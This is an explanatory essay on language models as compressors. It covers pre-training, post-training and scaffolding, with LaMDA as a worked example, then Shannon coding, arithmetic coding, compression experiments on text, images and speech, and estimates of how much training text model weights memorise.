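# Language models as compressed internet text: where their general ability comes from and what later training and software add

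## What is a base model, and what is built around it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around one. In the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Further training turns the base model into a model that answers questions, and ordinary software around the finished network gives it instructions, documents and the output of tools.

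Many people who build language models think the intelligence is already present in the base model, and that everything added afterwards only shapes it for conversation. To check that claim, we define "general intelligence" as competence across many tasks, including new ones. A system could have this competence without being conscious, having feelings or resembling a human mind.

### Tokens, weights and prediction

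The network works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four. Google's chatbot LaMDA used a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). The largest of the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

Given any text, the network assigns each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She put the kettle on to make a cup of", a good network gives most of the probability to "tea", some to "coffee" and almost none to "gravel". The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file at two bytes per weight. Nearly all current models arrange their weights in a design called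 the Transformer, in which each token's representation draws on the tokens around it. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, gives the example of "bank", where the word "river" nearby helps distinguish the side of a river from a bank that handles payments.

Pre-training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network a passage, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really came next, and charges a penalty of −log p. The penalty is zero when the network was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to more text. Over a text of T tokens, training pushes down the average

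L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. That is why this stage can run on trillions of tokens.

The model outputs only probabilities for the next token, so a separate routine generates the text. It picks one token, adds it to the end, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. The picking is called sampling, and several settings control it. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and at a temperature of zero the routine always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical current setting, a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.99. Because the routine draws at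 random, the same weights can give different answers to the same question.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete, so a quiz question may well produce more quiz questions. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) shows how a predictor can still be used for conversation. It describes a film script in which a person asks an AI assistant something, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. A machine that predicts the next word can fill in the missing reply one word at a time. Chatbots work the same way. Software places the user's message in a script, and the network continues it with the assistant's lines.

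### From base model to assistant

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, computer scientist and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates modern pre-training to around 2020 and the next two steps of the standard recipe to around 2022, the year of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

One of those steps is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the network still learns to predict the next token, but on example requests paired with good answers. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, and training adjusts its weights towards those that score well. In 2025 a further stage became standard, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program scores answers by running a unit test or checking the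 final result. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) attributes form to supervised fine-tuning, taste to preference training and judgment to verifiable rewards.

The order of these later training stages can vary. For its largest model, the K2 Team did reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. It trained five separate copies, including one for search, one for tool use and one for scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into a single model. It then used supervised fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of model from one base model: one that reasons at length before it answers, one that answers directly, and a research version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

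The boundary of the base model is also less clear than it used to be. Both teams added a "mid-training" stage, which keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully chosen text. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in theirs to prepare the model for post-training, and the K2 Team added records of software agents at work. Web text is also now only part of the training data. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training, and roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training data are synthetic, meaning generated by language models. So a base model from 2026 may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

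Pre-training takes most of the computation. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total arithmetic) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training the underlying GPT-3. The two later stages together therefore took less than 2 per cent as much computation as pre-training. Post-training's share has probably grown since. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model needed about 47 days for everything up to the finished base model and about 9 days for post-training, though the 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning alone. These figures don't show how much ability each stage contributes, since a stage that takes little computation can matter a great deal.

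Post-training is all the training after the base model. The scaffold, or harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory, search, checkers and loops that surround the finished network and operate while it runs.

### LaMDA, step by step

LaMDA is old by the standards of the field, but Google published a detailed account of how it was built. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a vice president at Google Research, was working with LaMDA when he argued in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that learning to predict sequences might be enough for general intelligence.

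Google pre-trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words, or 2.81 trillion tokens, of public dialogue and other web pages, whereas earlier dialogue models had trained on dialogue alone. The largest version had 137 billion weights and trained for about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips. The broader data made LaMDA's base model useful well beyond chat. In Google's announcement of *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) mention colleagues who used it to write programs and for zero-shot learning, which means doing tasks from a description alone.

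Paid workers then held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other workers labelled each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, and interesting or not. Another 8,000 conversations received safety labels. Workers also looked up LaMDA's factual claims and corrected its replies in a further 4,000 conversations. Agüera y Arcas writes of "a few thousand sample turns", which fits the number of conversations better than the number of turns. The safety set alone had 48,000 turns. Thoppilan and colleagues give 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another for the 6,400 conversations labelled for quality. Even 121,000 turns is a tiny fraction of the 13 billion utterances in the pre-training dialogue.

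LaMDA learned from these labels by predicting the next token, so a single network could both write replies and grade them. Each training example consisted of a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. Training penalised errors only on the final digit.

Google used the grader twice. It first ran the grader over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the best 800,000 and trained LaMDA further on those. Later, during live conversations, LaMDA produced a batch of candidate replies, and the same network graded them. Software threw out any candidate whose safety score fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

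3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user saw only the top-rated reply. Agüera y Arcas says each batch had "twenty or so" replies; Thoppilan and colleagues report 16 for the version without fine-tuning, which drew each token from the 40 most likely. Sometimes the grader rejected the whole batch, and the user got a blank response.

LaMDA could also consult a calculator, a translator and a search system. The network learned from the workers' corrections to begin its output with a word that addressed it to either the tools or the user. When the output was addressed to the tools, the surrounding program ran the query, added the result to the text and called the network again, up to a set number of times. For example, if a draft gave Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returned 35, the network would write a corrected sentence.

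| Step in LaMDA | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on 2.81 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Training on workers' quality and safety labels | Yes |
| Training on the 800,000 best dialogue turns | Yes |
| Training on examples of tool use | Yes |
| Fixed opening message that sets a role | No |
| Sampling a batch of candidate replies | No |
| Filtering and ranking the candidates | No |
| Running the calculator, translator or search | No |

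People often call everything in the lower seven rows "post-processing", but some of those rows are post-training, which changes the model's weights, and others are scaffold, which leaves them unchanged. LaMDA's grader was used in both ways. It selected training text, which permanently altered LaMDA, and it also selected replies, which did not change the network. A practical way to tell the two apart is to copy the weights to another computer and run them there with nothing else, because the copy includes the effects of post-training but not the scaffold.

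Current products have the same two layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, so any difference between them comes from outside the network. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. For the successor model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes software that sends many flagged questions to less capable models, so users may get a reply from a different model than the one they chose.

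### The two-file picture and its rivals

Karpathy gave the best-known statement of the view in November 2023, in an hour-long talk called *Intro to Large Language Models*. A language model, he said, is just two files. His example was Llama 2 70B, whose weights Meta had released. One file holds the model's 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about these systems, highlighted this calculation when he recommended the talk. The other file is a program that runs the parameters, which can be written in about 500 lines of C. With both files on a laptop, the model works without an internet connection. Karpathy considered the program well understood and said the "magic" was in the parameters, which he likened to a lossy zip file of a large piece of the internet. In his account, pre-training supplied the knowledge, and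 fine-tuning changed the format from web documents to helpful answers.

Agüera y Arcas had made a similar point about LaMDA, writing that its whole program would fit in a few hundred lines of code. In his view, complex sequence learning may be the key to reasoning, long-term planning and social understanding. He extends the idea to consciousness, but the claim about competence does not depend on that. The K2 Team more cautiously say that a model gets "most of its knowledge and its general language ability" from pre-training. Knowledge and fluency are less than competence at new tasks, so one can accept this and still doubt the stronger view. Verma looks instead at later training, in a chapter on reinforcement learning (RL) called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

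There are four main answers to where the ability lies. The first, which Karpathy's talk made popular, is that it lies in the pre-trained network and later steps only direct it. The second is that it lies in the text, since people did the thinking and wrote it down. Agüera y Arcas himself traces LaMDA's associations back through language to the experiences of others. The third is that it comes from later training. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy credits most of the progress of 2025 to longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size. The fourth is that it lies in the whole system, including the scaffold. For example, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in many languages, reports that the model Kimi 2.6 scored near zero in the harness used for the other models and had to be run in a different one.

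## In what sense is a language model a compressor?

Karpathy's comparison of a model's weights to a lossy zip file is an analogy. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, also provides an exact link between prediction and lossless compression, which lets the original be recovered exactly. Any program that assigns probabilities to text can compress text this way, and better predictions make smaller files.

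### Code length and Shannon's bound

A compressor gives short codes to likely things and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. Probabilities multiply along a text, which means that their logarithms add up. The ideal code length for a text of T tokens is therefore

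code length = −Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding the text takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. With a weaker model that gives each token a probability of 1/8, it takes 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 bits. Without a model, storing each token as its number in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits per token, or 45 bits in all.

Someone determined to beat 6 bits could reserve a one-bit code for this particular text. Other texts would then need longer codes, because there are only two one-bit codes, four two-bit codes and so on. Shannon worked out what this shortage means on average. Suppose a source produces each text x with probability ρ(x), and no code forms the beginning of another, so that a decoder can tell where each one ends. Then the average code length cannot fall below the entropy of the source:

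H(ρ) = −Σₓ ρ(x) log₂ ρ(x)

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing, so a real compressor has to use a model's estimate, π. Its average code length is then the cross-entropy:

H(ρ, π) = H(ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits wasted because the model's probabilities are wrong. It is zero only when the model matches the source. For example, a correct model of a fair coin uses 1 bit per flip. A model that gives heads a 90 per cent probability uses 0.15 bits for each head but 3.32 for each tail, an average of 1.74.

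Pre-training minimises this same cross-entropy, averaged per token. Training programs normally use natural logarithms, so the loss must be divided by ln 2 (about 0.693) to convert it to bits. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) mention a small model with a loss of 2.6 per token on web text, where a token averaged 3.92 bytes. That is 3.75 bits per token, or 0.96 bits per byte. An uncompressed byte takes 8 bits, so the model could shrink such text to about 12 per cent of its size. Training a language model therefore trains a compressor, even if compression is not the goal. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective".

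Some loss is unavoidable because a writer can often choose among several good next words, and no predictor could know which one will come. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) identifies this part of the loss as the entropy H(ρ). Badger and Neligeorge think accurate entropy estimates from large language models require too much computation at present, so it is unclear how close current models are to this minimum. They cite losses of 0.54 bits per byte for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from a mixed text collection called the Pile, and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3.

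### Arithmetic coding, step by step

Ideal code lengths are rarely whole numbers of bits. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but a file can store only whole bits, and rounding every token up to a whole number of bits would lose most of the compression. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this rounding by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1.

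The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It runs the model to get the probabilities for the first token, then cuts the interval into slices, one for each vocabulary entry in a fixed order. Each slice is as wide as its entry's probability. The encoder keeps the slice for the token that occurs and cuts it up in the same way for the next token. The table shows these steps for the three-token text above. We assume that the entries before the token that occurs have a combined probability of 0 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 1/4 at the third.

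| Step | Probability of the token | Probability of earlier entries | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 to 1 |
| First token | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Second token | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| Third token | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.28125 to 0.296875 |

The final interval is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities. The encoder now needs a binary number that identifies this interval. The binary fraction 0.010010 equals 0.28125, and every binary fraction that begins with those six digits lies inside the interval. The compressed file is therefore 010010, which is six bits long, the length given by the formula.

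To decode the file, the receiver runs the same model with the same weights. It cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into the same slices and finds that 0.28125 falls in the slice for the first token. It then gives the model this token as context, cuts up that slice, and finds the next token in the same way. The receiver also needs to know where to stop, so the sender includes the length of the text or a special final token.

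Slices rarely line up with binary digits so neatly. Delétang and colleagues encode the four letters "AIXI" with an invented model and get an interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The ideal length is about 5.7 bits and the actual code uses 7, compared with 32 for the plain letters. The code for a whole text is never more than 2 bits longer than the ideal, however long the text is.

The method is slow because the decoder cannot get the probabilities for token 500 until it has recovered token 499, and each token needs another run of the network. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on such compressors "have conveniently left out runtime considerations". *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) argues for using them in long-term archives, where the computation needed for compression is spread over many years of storage. Speed matters little for the question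 of what a language model is. Arithmetic coding is useful here because it lets anyone test a claim about prediction by measuring the size of a compressed file.

### The experiment with text, images and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured such files using one gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained on web pages, code and books.

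Chinchilla could take in only a few kilobytes at a time, so the team cut all the data into 2,048-byte pieces. Each image piece was a patch of 32 by 64 greyscale pixels, laid out in a single row with one byte per pixel. The team then converted the bytes into ordinary text characters. A byte has 256 possible values but the basic character set has only 128, so they dropped one bit from each image or sound byte and counted the dropped bits in the size of the compressed file.

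According to the abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a standard lossless format for images, compressed the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, its counterpart for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. The paper's results table gives worse figures for Chinchilla, 48.0 and 21.0 per cent, but they are still better than those for PNG and FLAC. The table below uses the figures from the results table. For the conventional programs, it gives the results on whole files, so FLAC's speech figure differs slightly from the one in the abstract.

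| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The results on images and speech were the most surprising, since Chinchilla had trained on text. Delétang and colleagues attribute them to in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed, but its predictions improve as it reads further into a piece, because the earlier bytes show what kind of data it is. The small Transformer in the table, which had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

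Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) did not find the same versatility. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, they tested Meta's Llama 2 7B on images and audio from the BBC, and the files grew to 182 and 163 per cent of their original size. The model therefore did worse than if it had treated all 256 byte values as equally likely. Li and colleagues used special byte tokens, whereas the DeepMind team had used ordinary characters. The BBC audio was also harder for conventional programs to compress than DeepMind's. A text model may compress images well, but the result seems to depend heavily on how the data is presented to it.

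Chinchilla's Wikipedia figure may partly reflect training on the test text, because its training data included Wikipedia. *Llamazip* (2025) warns of this problem, and Li and colleagues addressed it by sorting test documents by date. Llama 2 7B, whose training data ended in September 2022, compressed BBC news articles from 2017 to 2022 to about 7.7 per cent of their original size and articles from 2023 to 8.1 per cent, while gzip compressed the 2023 articles to 37.3 per cent. Training on the articles can therefore explain only a small part of the saving.

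### Counting the weights

*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) explains that the raw figures leave out the size of the network. Suppose Alice trains a network, uses it to compress a file and sends the file to Bob, who cannot open it without the network. If Alice has to send the network too, its size belongs in the total. Mahoney, who runs a long-standing contest to compress the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, applies this rule by adding the size of the decompression program to every entry.

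Counting a model's weights as part of the compressed file makes the results much worse for large models. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B shrank the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size. But its 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the total is 1,408.9 per cent, about fourteen times the size of the original file.

The weights are a fixed cost, though, and the saving grows with the amount of text. LZMA2, the best of the conventional programs on Wikipedia, reached 23.0 per cent. For N gigabytes of similar text, the two methods break even when

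14 + 0.089 N = 0.230 N

which gives N ≈ 99, or about 100 gigabytes, if both rates hold at that scale. The comparison favours LZMA2, which could look back over the whole file while the language model saw 2,048 bytes at a time. On pieces of that size, LZMA2 managed only 50.0 per cent, and the break-even point drops to about 34 gigabytes. For Chinchilla 70B against LZMA2 on the whole file, it is about 950 gigabytes. Large as these amounts are, they are small next to the tens of terabytes of text that recent models train on.

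Small networks can beat standard compressors on a single gigabyte of data, even when their weights count towards the compressed size. The Transformer with 3.2 million weights in the table compressed Wikipedia to 17.7 per cent of its original size, weights included. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained networks of up to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of data and tested them on data from other sources. Their best result on audio was 49 per cent with the weights counted, against 54 per cent for FLAC, but the networks did badly on any kind of data missing from their training. Tsai (2026) reports about 18 per cent on the Wikipedia file, also with the weights counted, using existing language models with no further training.

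*Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) disputes the rule, arguing that a model's complexity should not count when the sender and receiver have agreed on the model in advance, as Shannon's framework allows. That is reasonable when both already have the model, just as nobody adds the size of gzip to each file they send. The raw rate measures how well a model predicts, but the model's size must be included to measure how much a body of text has shrunk if the receiver starts without the model.

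### Two-part and prequential codes

Adding the weight file to the compressed data is an example of a two-part code. The sender first transmits the weights θ, at a cost of L(θ) bits, and then the data as encoded with those weights:

two-part length = L(θ) − Σₜ log₂ p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This formula penalizes complexity, since a larger model shortens the total code only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds in weights. But L(θ) depends on how the sender encodes the weights. Storing each weight in four bytes instead of two doubles L(θ) but hardly changes the predictions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general objection that a model can look simple under one encoding and complex under another. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that two-part codes are usually longer than necessary.

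A prequential code avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. Alice encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, which compresses it badly. Bob decodes the batch, and both of them train their networks on it in exactly the same way. Alice encodes the second batch with the slightly better network, and so on to the end. Bob finishes with the whole text and a trained network, although Alice never sent him a single weight. The total cost is

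prequential length = −Σₜ log₂ pₜ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where pₜ comes from a network that has trained only on earlier batches.

The model still adds to the length of the code, because the early batches compress poorly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures this added length as the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network reads a trillion tokens once, averages 3.2 bits per token and finishes at 3.0. The complete code takes 3.2 trillion bits, or 400 gigabytes. The model accounts for 0.2 bits per token, or 25 gigabytes. If the network has 70 billion weights, a two-part code that stores each weight in two bytes would use 140 gigabytes for the same model.

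Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that the two methods can produce messages of very different lengths. Bob already has 50,000 small photographs, and Alice wants to send him a label for each one, chosen from ten categories. Writing the labels down directly takes 166,000 bits. A two-part code with 32-bit weights takes more than 428 million, which makes deep learning look like a very poor way to compress data. A prequential code takes 45,300, about a quarter as many as writing the labels directly. The networks used in both codes classified about 93 per cent of new photographs correctly, so the difference does not come from better predictions.

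Prequential coding also works well on text. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues describe a program by Fabrice Bellard that trains a Transformer from scratch on the file it is compressing, and they name it as the leader in Mahoney's contest. Badger and Neligeorge put Transformer methods at 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia, or about 10.6 per cent of the original size. Bellard's program doesn't add any weights to the compressed size, but Bob has to repeat all of Alice's training to decompress the file.

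Both kinds of code are practical relatives of an ideal that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. His predictor combines every predictor q that a computer program could express and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The combined probability of a text x satisfies

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

for every q. The right-hand side is a two-part code with a program in place of the weights, so Solomonoff's predictor does at least as well as the best possible two-part code. No computer can actually run it, because there are infinitely many programs to combine and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish.

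### Can any compressor become a language model?

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. For "language modeling is compression" to be fully true, a good compressor should also yield a good predictor. Delétang and colleagues proposed finding the probability of a possible next token by compressing the text with and without it and counting the bits it adds. A token that adds k bits gets a weight of 2^(−k).

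They tried the recipe with gzip on a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. Gzip's continuations were jumbled letters, while Chinchilla 70B produced fluent sentences about peerages. Gzip is a much weaker compressor than Chinchilla, so a poor result was likely. But in October 2026, Mazor, Morgan and Pass proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that there is a deeper obstacle.

Their theorem concerns compressors that preserve order. If one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code must also come before the other's code. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the slices in the order of the vocabulary. The theorem has two halves:

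- If a predictor's expected code length is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build an order-preserving compressor that is within δ + 2 bits.
- If an order-preserving compressor is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a predictor that is also within δ bits.

The limit of δ bits applies to a complete text, however long it is. The simple recipe has no such limit, because it can lose a little at every token. Suppose each token is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. A compressor adds whole numbers of bits, so the recipe can only produce weights that are powers of two. If it gives 0 and 1 a weight of 1/2 each, it wastes an average of about 0.029 bits per token, or 29 bits over a thousand tokens.

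To prove the second half, Mazor and colleagues feed random bits into the decompressor and examine the resulting texts. A text with a code of ℓ bits appears with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), so texts with short codes appear often. A next-token predictor also needs the combined probability of all the texts that start with a given passage. Those texts are adjacent in dictionary order, and if the compressor preserves that order, so are the random strings that produce them. A computer can then find the two ends of that block quickly by repeatedly halving the search range. With an ordinary compressor, the strings may be scattered, and there could be too many to add up one at a time.

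For compressors that do not preserve order, the answer depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on them, and most experts believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. Mazor and colleagues imagine a source whose texts consist of a 2,000-bit generated string followed by the 1,000-bit seed that produced it. (The proof works for any sufficiently long seed.) A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can regenerate the first 2,000 bits from it. The compressed files are 1,000 bits long, which is exactly the source's entropy.

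A next-token predictor has to start with the generated string. Because the string looks random, encoding it takes about one bit per bit of text, or nearly 2,000 bits before the predictor reaches the seed. No efficient predictor can avoid this, and the gap between predictor and compressor grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the seed came first, prediction would be easy. A compressor can read the whole text before it writes anything, whereas a language model has to assign probabilities from left to right.

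Mazor and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions do not exist, not even in a slightly weaker form, then any efficient compressor does yield a predictor that is almost as good.

Every language model can serve as a compressor, and its loss determines the size of the compressed files. The theorem does not change this half of the slogan, but it limits the other half. Language modelling is only one kind of compression, and a program could compress a source extremely well while giving no practical way to predict it. The source in the proof is artificial, and the proof does not show that web text contains much material like it. Still, the equivalence between prediction and compression is not enough to show that good compression must bring the abilities of a language model.

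### Lossless files and lossy weights

Calling a language model a compressor can mean that the model, together with arithmetic coding, can compress any text without loss. Delétang and colleagues wrote about this kind of compression. It can also mean that the weights are a compressed copy of the training text, with much of the detail missing. Karpathy meant this when he compared the weights to a zip file. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar comparison by the writer Ted Chiang, who described a language model as a "blurry JPEG" of the web.

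The lossless claim follows from mathematics, provided that the model never gives zero probability to a token that occurs. It holds for text written after training ended, and even for random bytes. Random bytes do not get any smaller, though, and Chinchilla 70B turned a gigabyte of them into 1.008 gigabytes. Recovering a text always requires both the weights and the compressed file.

The claim about the weights is about what they hold without such a file. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or about 68 terabytes of text at 4 bytes per token. At 0.54 bits per byte, the rate for Llama 3.1 405B on the Pile, a lossless copy would take roughly 4.6 terabytes. The model's weights take up 758 gigabytes, a sixth of that. Unless its training text was far more repetitive than the Pile, the weights cannot hold all of it. Experiments are needed to find out which parts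 they do hold.

If a developer saved the prequential code for every batch during pre-training, the codes would together form a lossless copy of the training text. Developers have no reason to save these codes, so they keep the final weights, which are not a lossless copy on their own.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, treat training as lossy compression and explicitly separate this from the work of Delétang and colleagues. They use a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a good internal representation Z of an input X keeps only what helps to predict the output Y. Formally, it minimises

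I(X; Z) − β · I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to brevity. They followed an open model, OLMo 2 7B, through its pre-training. At first its representations held more and more information about both the input and the output. Later they lost information about the input that did not help with prediction. This is good evidence that training teaches a network to discard detail, but it describes how the network handles the text in front of it. It does not measure how much of the training text the weights contain.

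Lossless compression rates also do not measure how much text a model's weights store. Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent on Wikipedia is the size of a separate compressed file relative to the original text, and the weights are needed to decode that file.

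## How much of the training text do the weights still hold?

The weights of Llama 2 70B, the model in Karpathy's two-file picture, take up 140 gigabytes. In the same talk, he put its training text at roughly 10 terabytes, about 70 times as much. Even compressed to 0.54 bits per byte, the rate used earlier for K2-Horizon, a lossless copy of that text would be about five times the size of the weights, so most of the detail must be gone. We can't tell from file sizes how much of the 140 gigabytes holds actual passages rather than grammar, general knowledge or noise.

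### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage in bits by training small networks on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so a network can only get better at predicting a particular string by storing it. They avoided relying on what a model can recite, because a model may correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

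Their vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so each random token takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens takes 704. If a trained network can encode one of its training strings in 100 bits, the other 604 must be in the weights. Over a whole training set, this gives

stored bits = N · S · log₂ V − Σᵢ (code length of string i)

for N strings of S tokens each and a vocabulary of V. With few strings, the networks stored everything. As the team added more, the total rose and then levelled off, and the team took the highest total as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million weights reached about 25.1 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings. That is about 3.65 bits per weight.

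The main estimate is 3.6 bits stored per weight. Across 16 networks of different shapes, with two bytes per weight, the results ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits and averaged 3.51. Using four bytes per weight raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

For a model with 70 billion weights, 3.6 bits per weight would come to 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the 140-gigabyte file. If text compresses to 0.54 bits per byte, that is enough space for about 470 gigabytes of it, under 5 per cent of the 10 terabytes of training text. Even this is an overestimate, because text only compresses that well with a good general predictor, which has to fit in the same weights.

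This is a long extrapolation, because the networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, and a 70-billion-weight model is 3,500 times the size of the largest. Other experiments have given lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2 bits, as a lower bound, for a small set of extra weights added to an existing model. At 0.8 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model would hold 7 gigabytes, and at 2 bits it would hold 17.5. Training may not find the most efficient way to store the data, so all these methods can miss some capacity, and the 31.5 gigabytes is best read as a rough estimate rather than an upper limit.

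### What happens with real text

Real text has patterns, so a low code length no longer proves that a network has stored the passage. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each network with a reference model, which had learned from much more text. If the network gives a passage x the probability p(x) and the reference model gives it r(x), then

memorised bits = log₂ max(p(x), r(x)) − log₂ r(x)

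If the reference model needs 120 bits to encode a passage and the network needs 50, the network has memorised 70 bits. If the passage is a simple sum that both models predict equally well, the formula gives zero.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on short passages of web text, after removing duplicates. When the training set was very small, the networks could reproduce all of it. Once the data exceeded a network's capacity, the network began to memorise less and predict new text better. The researchers suggest that a network with no room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which produces general patterns. With the largest training sets, the networks completed passages from training hardly more often than passages they had never seen. Anyone with a good grasp of English might have guessed the text they still completed correctly.

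The researchers also tried to tell from a network's loss whether a given passage had been in its training data. They used the small networks to derive a formula for how well this should work, measured by a score on which 0.5 means guessing, and then tested the formula on two larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three sizes of training set, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For a model with about 124 million weights, the middle prediction was less accurate, at 0.75 compared with an observed 0.66. The formula therefore predicts the trend in larger models better than the exact scores. For current models, which train on at least a hundred tokens per weight, it predicts that this test does no better than guessing on an average passage.

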